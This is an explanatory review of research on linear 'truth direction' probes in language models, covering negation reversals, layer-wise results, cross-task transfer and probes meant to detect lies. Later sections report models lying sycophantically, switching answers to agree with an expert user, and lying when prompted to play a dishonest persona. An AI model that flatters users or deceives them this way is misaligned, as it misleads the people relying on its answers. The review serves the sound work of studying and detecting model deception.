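In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) first tested whether two kinds of probe could handle negation, then set out their requirements for belief. They ran the tests on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers.

Azaria and Mitchell developed the first kind of probe and trained it on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. It is a small neural network with several layers rather than a weighted sum, so it does not define a single direction. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on every subject except science, then tested them on the science statements and on negated versions of some of them, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They did the same with companies. About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would get about 50 per cent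 right. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Other subjects | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Science, negated | Other subjects | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, negated | All subjects, plus negated companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Other subjects | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated | Other subjects | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
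| Companies, negated | All subjects, plus negated science | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

A probe that classified every statement containing "not" as false would be right about half the time on negated statements. The tested probe was right only 37 per cent of the time, so it must be systematically labelling some negated statements the wrong way round.

In the third and sixth rows, the training data included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements about another subject. This helped less than one might expect, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that only correlates with truth in the training data. However, the training data contained few negated statements. For the third row, it included 550, compared with roughly 16,000 affirmative statements.

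The second kind of probe, CCS, used contrast pairs made up of a statement and its negation, so these probes were trained on both polarities. The linear ones reached a very low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but their accuracy was only 53 to 56 per cent. Those figures overstate their success, because either end of a CCS direction may count as "true", so accuracy cannot fall below 50 per cent. Some nonlinear CCS probes had learned to detect which statement in the pair contained the negation, although normalization is supposed to prevent this.

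### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for the reversal. True and false statements separate along one direction if they are affirmative and along another if they are negated, and both directions are combinations of the same two vectors:

**h** = **μ** + τ**t_G** + τp**t_P**

Here **μ** is the average activation of the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector **t_G** is a general truth direction that stays the same for affirmative and negated statements, while **t_P** reverses between them.

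**t_P** follows the product τp, not simply whether a sentence contains "not". The product is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). For statements about cities, it is +1 whenever the city is in the named country. So **t_P** may represent whether the city is in that country, while **t_G** may represent whether the whole sentence, including any "not", is true.

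As an invented example, let **μ** be zero, **t_G** = (1, 0) and **t_P** = (0, 2).

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score, fitted on affirmatives | Score, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Egypt | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Egypt | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

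A mass-mean probe fitted on the first two rows points along (1, 2), which is **t_G** + **t_P**. It classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly.

The general rule takes one line. Relative to **μ**, a true negated statement has the activation **t_G** − **t_P**. If **t_G** has length g and **t_P** has length q, its score is

(**t_G** + **t_P**)·(**t_G** − **t_P**) = g² − q²

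and a false negated statement gets the opposite score. The cross terms cancel, so this holds whether or not the two vectors are at right angles. If they are, a true affirmative statement scores g² + q².

| g | q | True affirmative | True negated | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The probe therefore labels negated statements correctly if **t_G** is longer than **t_P**, performs at chance if the two are equally long, and labels them backwards if **t_P** is longer. It labels every affirmative statement correctly in all three cases, so accuracy on affirmative statements doesn't show whether the probe works on negated ones.

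Real activations are noisier, but *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a case close to the first row. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, a direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). If **t_G** and **t_P** are at right angles, this cosine equals (g² − q²)/(g² + q²), so **t_P** would be about 1.6 times as long as **t_G**.

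Training on both polarities fixes the reversal. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the average true activation is halfway between **t_G** + **t_P** and **t_G** − **t_P**, which is **t_G**. The average false activation is −**t_G**, so the mass-mean direction contains no **t_P**. In the example, it points along (1, 0) and classifies all four statements correctly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements that the affirmative direction had reversed. A layer can therefore have a usable truth direction even if the affirmative direction reverses negated statements.

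Adding a few negated statements to the training data does little to remove **t_P** from the mass-mean direction. If a fraction f of the training statements is negated, and half of each polarity is true, the direction is proportional to **t_G** + (1 − 2f)**t_P**. With 550 negated statements among some 16,600, f is about 0.03 and **t_P** keeps 93 per cent of its weight. Levinstein and Herrmann's neural-network probes need not follow this formula, but it makes the disappointing results in their third row less surprising.

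However, the two-direction account does not explain why CCS failed. In the example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have activations (1, 2) and (−1, 2), so they differ by 2**t_G**. The **t_P** part is the same in both, and CCS trains a probe to give opposite answers within each pair, so the probe should ignore **t_P**. Perhaps **t_G** was weak in the late layers of LLaMA 30B, or the probe could satisfy the loss more easily using other features.

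A method without truth labels can also find **t_P**. Vicidomini took pairs of a true and a false statement with the same polarity, mixed affirmative pairs with negated ones, and looked for the dominant direction of the differences within pairs. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with **t_P** and 0.157 with **t_G**. The formula predicts this whenever **t_P** is longer than **t_G**, because the method picks the direction that accounts for the largest differences.

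Bürger and colleagues used their account to build a probe called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), TTPD subtracts the average activation, fits one direction to the truth labels and another to the polarity labels, and combines an activation's scores on the two into a single probability. Unlike **t_P**, the second direction indicates whether a statement contains a negation, so the probe can correct for any overall shift that "not" causes. The drawback is that every training statement needs two labels. In Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, TTPD classifies simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detects lies in more realistic scenarios with 95 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression.

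A reader of that summary asked whether **t_G** might itself be a mixture of other features, such as one that reverses in French text. Training only on affirmative statements hides the difference between **t_G** and **t_P**, and training only on English could also hide a direction that depends on language. Bürger replied that he could not rule this out. The direction had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation, but he thought he would need to test many more kinds of change to be confident.

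### The same test at every layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi fitted a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model trained to follow instructions. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on the negated versions.

From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements they had not seen. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but in the middle layers the same kind of probe separated true statements from false ones well. Someone choosing a layer by its performance on affirmative statements could have picked either layer 5 or layer 20, and the two would have led to opposite conclusions about whether the model has a consistent truth direction.

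They also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for **t_P** and 0.10 for **t_G**. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, it was about 0.33 for each. In later layers, **t_G** explained the larger share and the share for **t_P** declined. If we treat these shares as rough stand-ins for q² and g², the formula predicts a reversal at layer 7, near-chance performance at layer 12 and success in later layers, which fits the pattern in the AUROCs.

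Poulis, Crovella and Terzi conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. This seems right, at least for the models they tested, but the same equation can still describe every layer if g and q can change between layers. The layer-by-layer results are evidence against the idea that models represent truth in a fixed two-dimensional arrangement.

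They describe the early probes as primarily capturing sentence polarity. This cannot be literally correct, because the training statements were all affirmative, so a feature that recorded only polarity could not separate the true ones from the false ones. A better description is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country match, and later layers apply the "not". A probe that tracked plausibility would show the same reversal, as Marks and Tegmark's negated datasets show, and the variance shares are consistent with both explanations. Patching activations between runs, layer by layer, would show more directly when the "not" takes effect.

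The depth at which the reversal ends also differs between models. Vicidomini found the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14, about halfway through the model, a layer he had chosen using affirmative data. The results from LLaMA 30B fit the pattern less well, because the reversed verdicts came from the last nine of its 60 layers, well after a model should have processed the negation. That model was older, and the probes were nonlinear and applied to the last word of the sentence instead of the full stop. Any of these differences might contribute to the late reversal, although Levinstein and Herrmann found in initial tests that using the last word or the full stop made little difference.

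### The probe or the model

When a probe fails on negated statements, the cause might be how it was fitted or the model itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that the cause is the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventors, and tested each probe on negated statements about the same topic. They counted a topic as passed if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

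| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-trained versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-trained version | 6 |

More capable models did better. Bao and colleagues used four types of probe, from the mass-mean probe to a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and the type made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. They also checked that the probes were not producing a truth direction that the model did not have. Probes on the trained Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.0 on statements about animals, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers. They conclude that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann reported comes from the language model, and that simple probes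 are enough when a model represents truth consistently.

The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. An AUROC of 0.51 counts as a pass, though a probe that ranks only 51 per cent of pairs correctly would be useless as a target for editing. Bao and colleagues also read each model at a single layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 12 or 13. That is about where Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found **t_G** and **t_P** equally strong, so some topics should score just above 0.5 and others just below. Reading a few layers later might have given a higher score. A more capable model might therefore represent truth more consistently, or it might just finish processing the "not" by the layer that Bao and colleagues read. Testing every layer of every model would distinguish these explanations.

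The largest model in any of these experiments has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. If consistency does improve with capability, current frontier models should pass easily, but that is an extrapolation.

### What the test can rule out

A high AUROC on both affirmative and negated statements counts against several other properties that a direction might track instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might pick up this way, including "true and contains no negation". A direction for that property would give every negated statement the same low score, so its AUROC on negated statements would be 0.5. A direction for plausibility, or for whether two names belong together, would have an AUROC below 0.5 on those statements.

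This test cannot separate the four readings, because they all predict a low score for "Paris is not in France". Adding "not" also changes the prescribed answer, since the answer to a plain question about that sentence should be "false".

Negating a popular misconception also does not help distinguish a truth direction from one that tracks common opinion. A common-opinion direction would score the misconception high and its negation low, but the high score on the misconception is already enough to tell the two directions apart.

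Failing the negation test is more informative than passing it. If a direction reverses negated statements about easy facts, scoring the true ones as false and the false ones as true, it cannot encode truth. It cannot encode common opinion either, since people who think that Paris is in France do not also think that it isn't. It may still encode the model's belief, because a weak model that ignores the word "not" may answer that "Paris is not in France" is true, which would match the reversed score. A tester therefore has to ask the model about the negated statements as well as probe it. If the model answers correctly while the direction reverses, the direction does not encode the belief behind the answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* did not compare its probes with the models' answers, but the models would probably answer correctly despite the reversals it found in early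 layers, since later layers resolve the negation.

A reversed direction would also be a harmful target, because editing the model to make its statements agree with that direction would push it to deny true statements such as "Paris is not in Egypt."

### Running the test

The following procedure avoids the main pitfalls.

1. Write each fact in four forms: true and false, affirmative and negated. Ask the model plain questions about all four and set aside the facts where its answers to the negated forms are wrong.
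2. Divide the data by fact, so that all four forms of a fact are either in the training data or in the test data. Otherwise the probe can meet a test fact in training under another form.
3. At every layer, fit a direction on the affirmative training statements only. Compute the AUROC on affirmative and negated test statements separately. Accuracy is a poorer measure here because "not" can shift all the scores up or down, which puts the dividing line in the wrong place without changing the ranking.
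4. Fit a second direction on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, with half of each true. If the affirmative-only direction fails on negation and the balanced one succeeds, the layer does have a truth direction that works for both polarities, and the affirmative training data had mixed it with **t_P**. If both fail, try another layer.
5. Choose the layer using one set of facts and report results on another. When Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within 45 pairs of statements and kept the best of 29 layers, the AUROC still averaged 0.59, so a score slightly above 0.5 means little.
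6. Test the balanced direction on a wording of negation that was absent from its training data, such as "It is false that Paris is in France". Once "not" is in the training data, handling it correctly is no longer evidence that the direction carries over to anything new.

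## Testing the direction on new subjects and tasks

A truth direction that works on negated statements may still fail on subjects other than the one used to find it. An assistant answers questions about medicine, arithmetic and its user's opinions, and an edit based on statements about cities would affect all of those answers. Researchers disagree about how well truth directions generalize to new subjects and tasks, partly because some test statements the model reads and others test answers it writes.

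### Building and reading a transfer matrix

To build a *transfer matrix*, a researcher fits a probe on part of each of several datasets, then tests every probe on the remaining part of every dataset. In this invented example, rows are training datasets, columns are test datasets, and entries are AUROCs.

| Trained on | Cities | Translations | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
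| Translations | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The diagonal shows how each probe does on new items from its own dataset, and the other scores in a column should be judged against it. The arithmetic probe gets 0.85 on arithmetic, so the activations contain that much information about whether a sum is right, and the cities probe, at 0.52, misses nearly all of it. If the diagonal entry were also 0.52, the low score would not show a fault in the cities probe. The translations probe's 0.20 means that it usually ranks wrong sums above right ones. The arithmetic probe works on cities even though the cities probe does not work on arithmetic, so a matrix need not be symmetric.

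Some studies report accuracy instead of AUROC, so a low entry may reflect a misplaced dividing line and not a poor ranking.

### How much the wording gives away

A high entry in the matrix is evidence about the model only if a classifier could not score as high from the text alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trains classifiers on short runs of letters and words, without a language model, and calls their score the *floor*. The table compares floors with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published for their mass-mean probes on LLaMA-2.

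| Training data | Test data | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, wording predicts truth no better than guessing, while the probes are nearly perfect. The first row is especially good evidence because true negated translations tend to be improbable text, so a probe that detected plausibility would have failed there too.

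The last row shows how a probe can fail. In the "larger than" dataset, statements with a high number first and a low number last are true. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" makes them false, so a classifier that has learned the positions of the number words gets every new statement wrong. The 13B probe did almost as badly, and may have learned little more than the sizes of the two numbers. Within either number dataset, a classifier that uses only the wording scores at least 0.97, so a perfect score on the diagonal would not be evidence that a probe detects truth.

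Garg's control accounts only for surface features of the text. A probe could beat it by using anything else the model computes, such as how confident the model is. Ruling that out requires further baselines.

### Statements read and answers written

Marks and Tegmark's probes predicted whether statements given to the models were true. In studies of question answering, the probe usually predicts whether the model's own answer is correct.

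Testing a direction on statements the model reads is different from testing it on the model's own answers. Suppose a model believes that Bucharest is the capital of Hungary. A direction that encodes its beliefs should give a low score when the model reads "Budapest is the capital of Hungary". If someone asks the model for the capital, it answers "Bucharest", and the same direction should give a high score because the model believes that answer. A model that always gives its best guess believes each of its answers more than the alternatives, so a belief direction could separate its right answers from its wrong ones only by how confident the model was.

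A probe for the correctness of a model's own answers largely tests whether the model's activations show when it is guessing. Its failure on a new task is therefore weaker evidence against a belief direction than a failure on statements supplied to the model would be.

### Probes for the model's own answers

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters on questions from seven datasets. Three datasets cover general knowledge, one biology, one reading comprehension, and two mathematical word problems. Another language model marked the answers. For each dataset, the researchers fitted a linear probe to predict which answers were correct.

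The probes carried over between the three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Their directions also differed, with most pairs having a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the pair from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the general-knowledge datasets, exceeded 0.7. When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use as few entries of the activation as possible, most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of their entries.

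Even a probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the other six directions also did worse, as did a more complex probe that could send different inputs to different sub-networks. When probes trained on six tasks were applied to answers from the seventh, they classified 34 per cent of the wrong answers as correct on average. The most cautious way of setting the threshold cut this to 9 per cent, but the probes then identified only 24 per cent of the correct answers.

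One argument for separate directions is weak. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven probes trained on one dataset each. Azizian and colleagues reason that the directions must be nearly at right angles, because overlapping ones would interfere when added. But directions that point the same way reinforce each other when added, so the result would also fit a shared direction.

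In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on ten datasets and four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families. They found that a probe's performance depends on which token it reads. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, information about correctness is concentrated at "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, moving the probe from the end of the response to the last token of the exact answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

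Each entry in their transfer matrix is the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so it cannot fall below 0.5. This score is reasonable for testing whether a probe carries any information, but it counts a reversed direction as a success. Most entries were above 0.5, which is therefore weaker evidence for a common direction than it appears.

Orgad and colleagues then subtracted from the probes' performance that of a baseline that uses only the lowest output score the model gave to any token in its exact answer. The probes rarely beat this baseline on a new dataset, so the signal they shared across tasks may have been little more than the model's confidence in its wording. They did beat it between tasks that need similar skills, both among datasets that require recalling facts and among datasets that require common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truth in several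 skill-specific ways.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, suspected that earlier results depended on falsehoods that were too easy to detect. They probed Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B with the kind of small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had used. Azaria and Mitchell had made false statements by inserting random wrong values, such as "Tantalum has the symbol Cs". Servedio and colleagues instead picked wrong values to which the model assigned a high probability, such as "Tm". They trained each probe on some subjects and tested it on another. At layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, average accuracy over five subjects fell from 0.83 on the original statements to 0.74 on the new ones. The false statements were often more probable than the true ones, so plausibility cannot explain the probes' remaining success.

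The probes did much worse on the models' own statements. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer every TriviaQA question ten times, and kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time. The statements included "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Average accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.60 at every layer tested. The probes had been trained on the same sort of statement, from other quiz websites, so the change from template sentences to natural ones doesn't fully explain the low accuracy.

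Servedio and colleagues take a mixture of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model knows the fact but tends to hallucinate. The mixture could equally mean that the model has no settled view. In that case, a belief direction should give both answers middling scores, and its accuracy should be near chance. The result counts against the strict truth reading, on which the direction should pick out the right answer even if the model has no settled view.

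### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

The studies of question answering changed the subject, difficulty and form of the text at once. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi used only supplied statements and increased the difficulty in steps. Their factual tasks all rely on knowing which country each city is in.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
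| Two facts | Paris is in France, and Dortmund is in Germany (shortened). |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |

At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on single facts also worked on pairs of facts and on lists of two cities, where the model can check each city separately instead of counting. It failed on lists of five. Training on lists of two did not help much. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Performance dropped once lists had three cities.

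Arithmetic followed the same pattern. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three. Yet the one-operation probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks. Shared wording is unlikely to explain this, since the sums contain no cities or countries. Transfer in this experiment therefore seems to depend more on how hard the statements are than on whether they concern arithmetic or geography.

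Poulis, Crovella and Terzi did not check whether the model could do the hard tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model that has to judge a list of five cities without writing out its reasoning may often not know the answer, and then it has little belief for a direction to encode. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the probe that scored 0.82 found some information in the activations that the other probe missed. A wording-only control on the counting task would show how much of that information comes from the text itself.

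They also tested whether asking the model to judge the statement makes a difference, by putting "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with this request were nearly at right angles to those found without it. Different wordings of the request gave similar directions, so the change was systematic. With the request, a probe trained on two-operation sums reached 0.96 on simple facts, where it had done poorly before, but it still did poorly on the harder factual tasks.

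Most of the change in direction came from the word "Answer". When the researchers kept the question but dropped that word, the directions were close to those found without any request. A plausible explanation is that the model is about to give its verdict at "Answer:", so the probe detects the planned output instead of an assessment made while processing the statement. Anyone who wants to correct a model's output needs to know which of these the probe has found.

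### Training on many datasets

A probe fitted on one dataset can rely on that dataset's quirks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task for *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained a logistic regression probe only on TruthfulQA, a question set used in many earlier studies. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the probe's accuracy was 82 per cent on new TruthfulQA items but averaged 54 per cent across eight other datasets. Asking the model whether the answer was correct was more accurate on those eight, at 63 per cent.

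They then trained a probe on 41 datasets and tested it on the other eight, which covered three tasks absent from training (sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation). Accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, 14 points higher than with the probe trained on one dataset. About ten examples from each dataset were enough, so the variety of the data mattered much more than the amount.

Success on new tasks is better evidence for a shared direction than success on the training tasks would have been. But 70 per cent accuracy still means three errors in ten, and some of the gain may come from the false answers used in the test. Many datasets came with only correct answers, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write convincing wrong ones. Its style would still be present when the subject changed, so a probe could do well on new tasks by detecting that style without representing truth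 at all.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs of attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They selected the most useful heads from across the model and joined their outputs into one long list. The resulting probe is a linear boundary, but unlike the truth directions described so far, it does not correspond to a single vector that one could add to the residual stream at one layer.

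The contrast with Azizian and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Liu and colleagues used nearly seven times as many training datasets and mostly supplied the answers, while Azizian and colleagues used answers the model wrote itself. Neither set of results shows what would happen with many datasets of the model's own answers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these findings in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. Their main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than those in the question-answering studies.

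They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the model's reply labels a described action as wrong or not wrong

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the claims. It made false versions by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting a wrong name, so no single cue reveals whether a claim is true. The claims appear in the prompt as the assistant's replies.

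To study *sycophantic lying*, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. They counted a response as a lie if the user favoured a different option from the model's original answer and the model switched to it. They paired each lie with an honest response to the same question and biography, in which the user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot distinguish them by detecting agreement.

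In *expectation-inverted lying*, Ying and colleagues prompt the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers count a true statement as a lie and a false one as honest.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. This is strong evidence that the five kinds share something. It may not be truth in the strict sense, though, because claims about fiction, such as that Frodo carried a ring, are not literally true. The shared property could be that each statement is a correct answer to the question.

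On the two kinds of lying, the same probes scored only about 0.55. For sycophancy, this may be partly because some of the "lies" were sincere. A model that is told a physics professor favours option D might come to believe that D is correct, and the model did switch answers more often when it had been unsure. Ying and colleagues found much the same result when they kept only cases where the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.5. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because people also change confident opinions when an expert disagrees.

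In the expectation-inverted case, the labels are reversed, so a direction that followed truth should score close to 0, and one that followed the prescribed answer should score close to 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the ordinary truth directions barely separated true from false statements once the prompt had asked for dishonesty. In the opposite transfer test, the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Flipping its sign would give 0.72, so its direction was related to truth.

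When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were built from. A base model has only learned to predict text, and further training, called *post-training*, turns it into an assistant. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethical) detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70B base model and 0.62 in its chat version, and 0.74 and 0.59 in the 8B models. Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. They suggest that this shift might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. That is possible, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur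 together. There is still a practical reason to refit a direction after every round of post-training, because one from the base model may no longer detect the same lies.

### Measuring how alike two directions are

Azizian and colleagues found that the cosine between two directions predicted transfer only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure because it treats all dimensions of the activation equally, while their data varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without affecting their scores.

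Their alternative, the *Mahalanobis cosine*, weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(**w**_A, **w**_B) = (**w**_A·Σ**w**_B) / (√(**w**_A·Σ**w**_A) √(**w**_B·Σ**w**_B))

Here **w**_A and **w**_B are the directions fitted on datasets A and B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset. Leaving out Σ gives the ordinary cosine.

Suppose activations have two entries that vary independently, with a variance of 9 for the first and 1 for the second. The product of the two directions' first entries then counts nine times as much as the product of their second entries. For **w**_A = (1, 1) and **w**_B = (1, −1), the numerator is 9 − 1 = 8 and each square root in the denominator is √10, so the weighted cosine is 0.8.

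| **w**_A | **w**_B | Ordinary cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 0.8 | 0 |

The directions in the first row are at right angles but give similar scores, because they match in the entry that varies most. Those in the second row look similar but give unrelated scores.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is not very surprising, because **w**_A·Σ**w**_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the weighted cosine their correlation. If probe B separates the classes in its own dataset almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will also separate them well. Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe fitted on labelled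 data from the test domain, and those labels could be used to test probe A directly.

The formula is still a useful warning about the ordinary cosine. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues found between tasks, and that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found between prompts, are weak evidence that the directions are separate. Their transfer scores do not depend on the cosine, so the warning does not apply to them.

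### What failed transfer leaves open

Two domains can share a truth direction even when a direction found in one fails to transfer to the other. The table shows two invented models and two subjects, A and B. In the first model, the first entry marks truth in both subjects, while the second also tracks truth but with opposite signs in A and B. In the second model, a different entry marks truth in each subject. The directions are rescaled mass-mean directions.

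| | Shared direction | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| True, subject A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| False, subject A | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| True, subject B | (1, −2) | (0, 1) |
| False, subject B | (−1, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Direction fitted on A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Its scores on B (true, false) | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Direction fitted on both | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Its scores on A and on B (true, false) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

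In both models, the direction fitted on A fails on B. In the first model, it fails because it mixes a general component with one that does not transfer, which also causes the reversal on negated statements. Ying and colleagues are therefore right that failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction.

But the direction fitted on both subjects succeeds in both models, even the one where the subjects share no direction. In that model, the fitted direction is the sum of two unrelated directions. So the success of joint training doesn't show that the subjects share a direction either.

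Testing on a third subject that neither probe was trained on would distinguish the two models. If the first entry marks truth in general, the direction (1, 0) should work on the new subject. If every subject has its own entry, the direction (1, 1) should fail. Azizian and colleagues ran this kind of test and found a large drop in performance, while Liu and colleagues had partial success. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain they tested. They held out individual items, which guards against the probe memorising statements but not against it adding up separate directions for each domain.

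### Whether a jointly trained direction is one concept

The labels also create a problem for the joint probe, which has to give "Paris is in France" a high score in an ordinary prompt and a low score after a request for dishonest statements. A direction that encoded truth, the model's belief or common opinion would score the sentence the same way in both cases. So would a direction for the speaker's belief, since a dishonest person still knows where Paris is. Of the five hypotheses, only the prescribed answer fits all the labels. The joint direction therefore does not simply encode truth, and a fairer search for a general truth direction would leave out the expectation-inverted data.

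Ying and colleagues offer more direct evidence by erasing directions. They fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. The next four, all at right angles to it and to each other, also did well on every domain. So even if general directions exist, no single one is "the" truth direction. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance in most others.

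In a second experiment, the researchers erased all the linear information about one kind of truth and refitted the probes. Each remaining probe still worked perfectly on its own domain but transferred to only some of the others. Which transfers failed depended on what they had erased. They fitted a simple model of overlapping directions to these results, and it assigned the most weight to directions that three to six domains share.

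This picture does not fit well with the paper's explanation of why transfer fails. The main text says probes fail to transfer because they do not fully recover a general direction. The appendix says they fail because there are several partly shared directions, and that more varied training data would not be enough to fix this. The erasure results favour the appendix's explanation. They support a common concept behind the five kinds of truth, where probes transfer without joint training, but not one that also covers sycophancy, where the direction works only after training on sycophancy.

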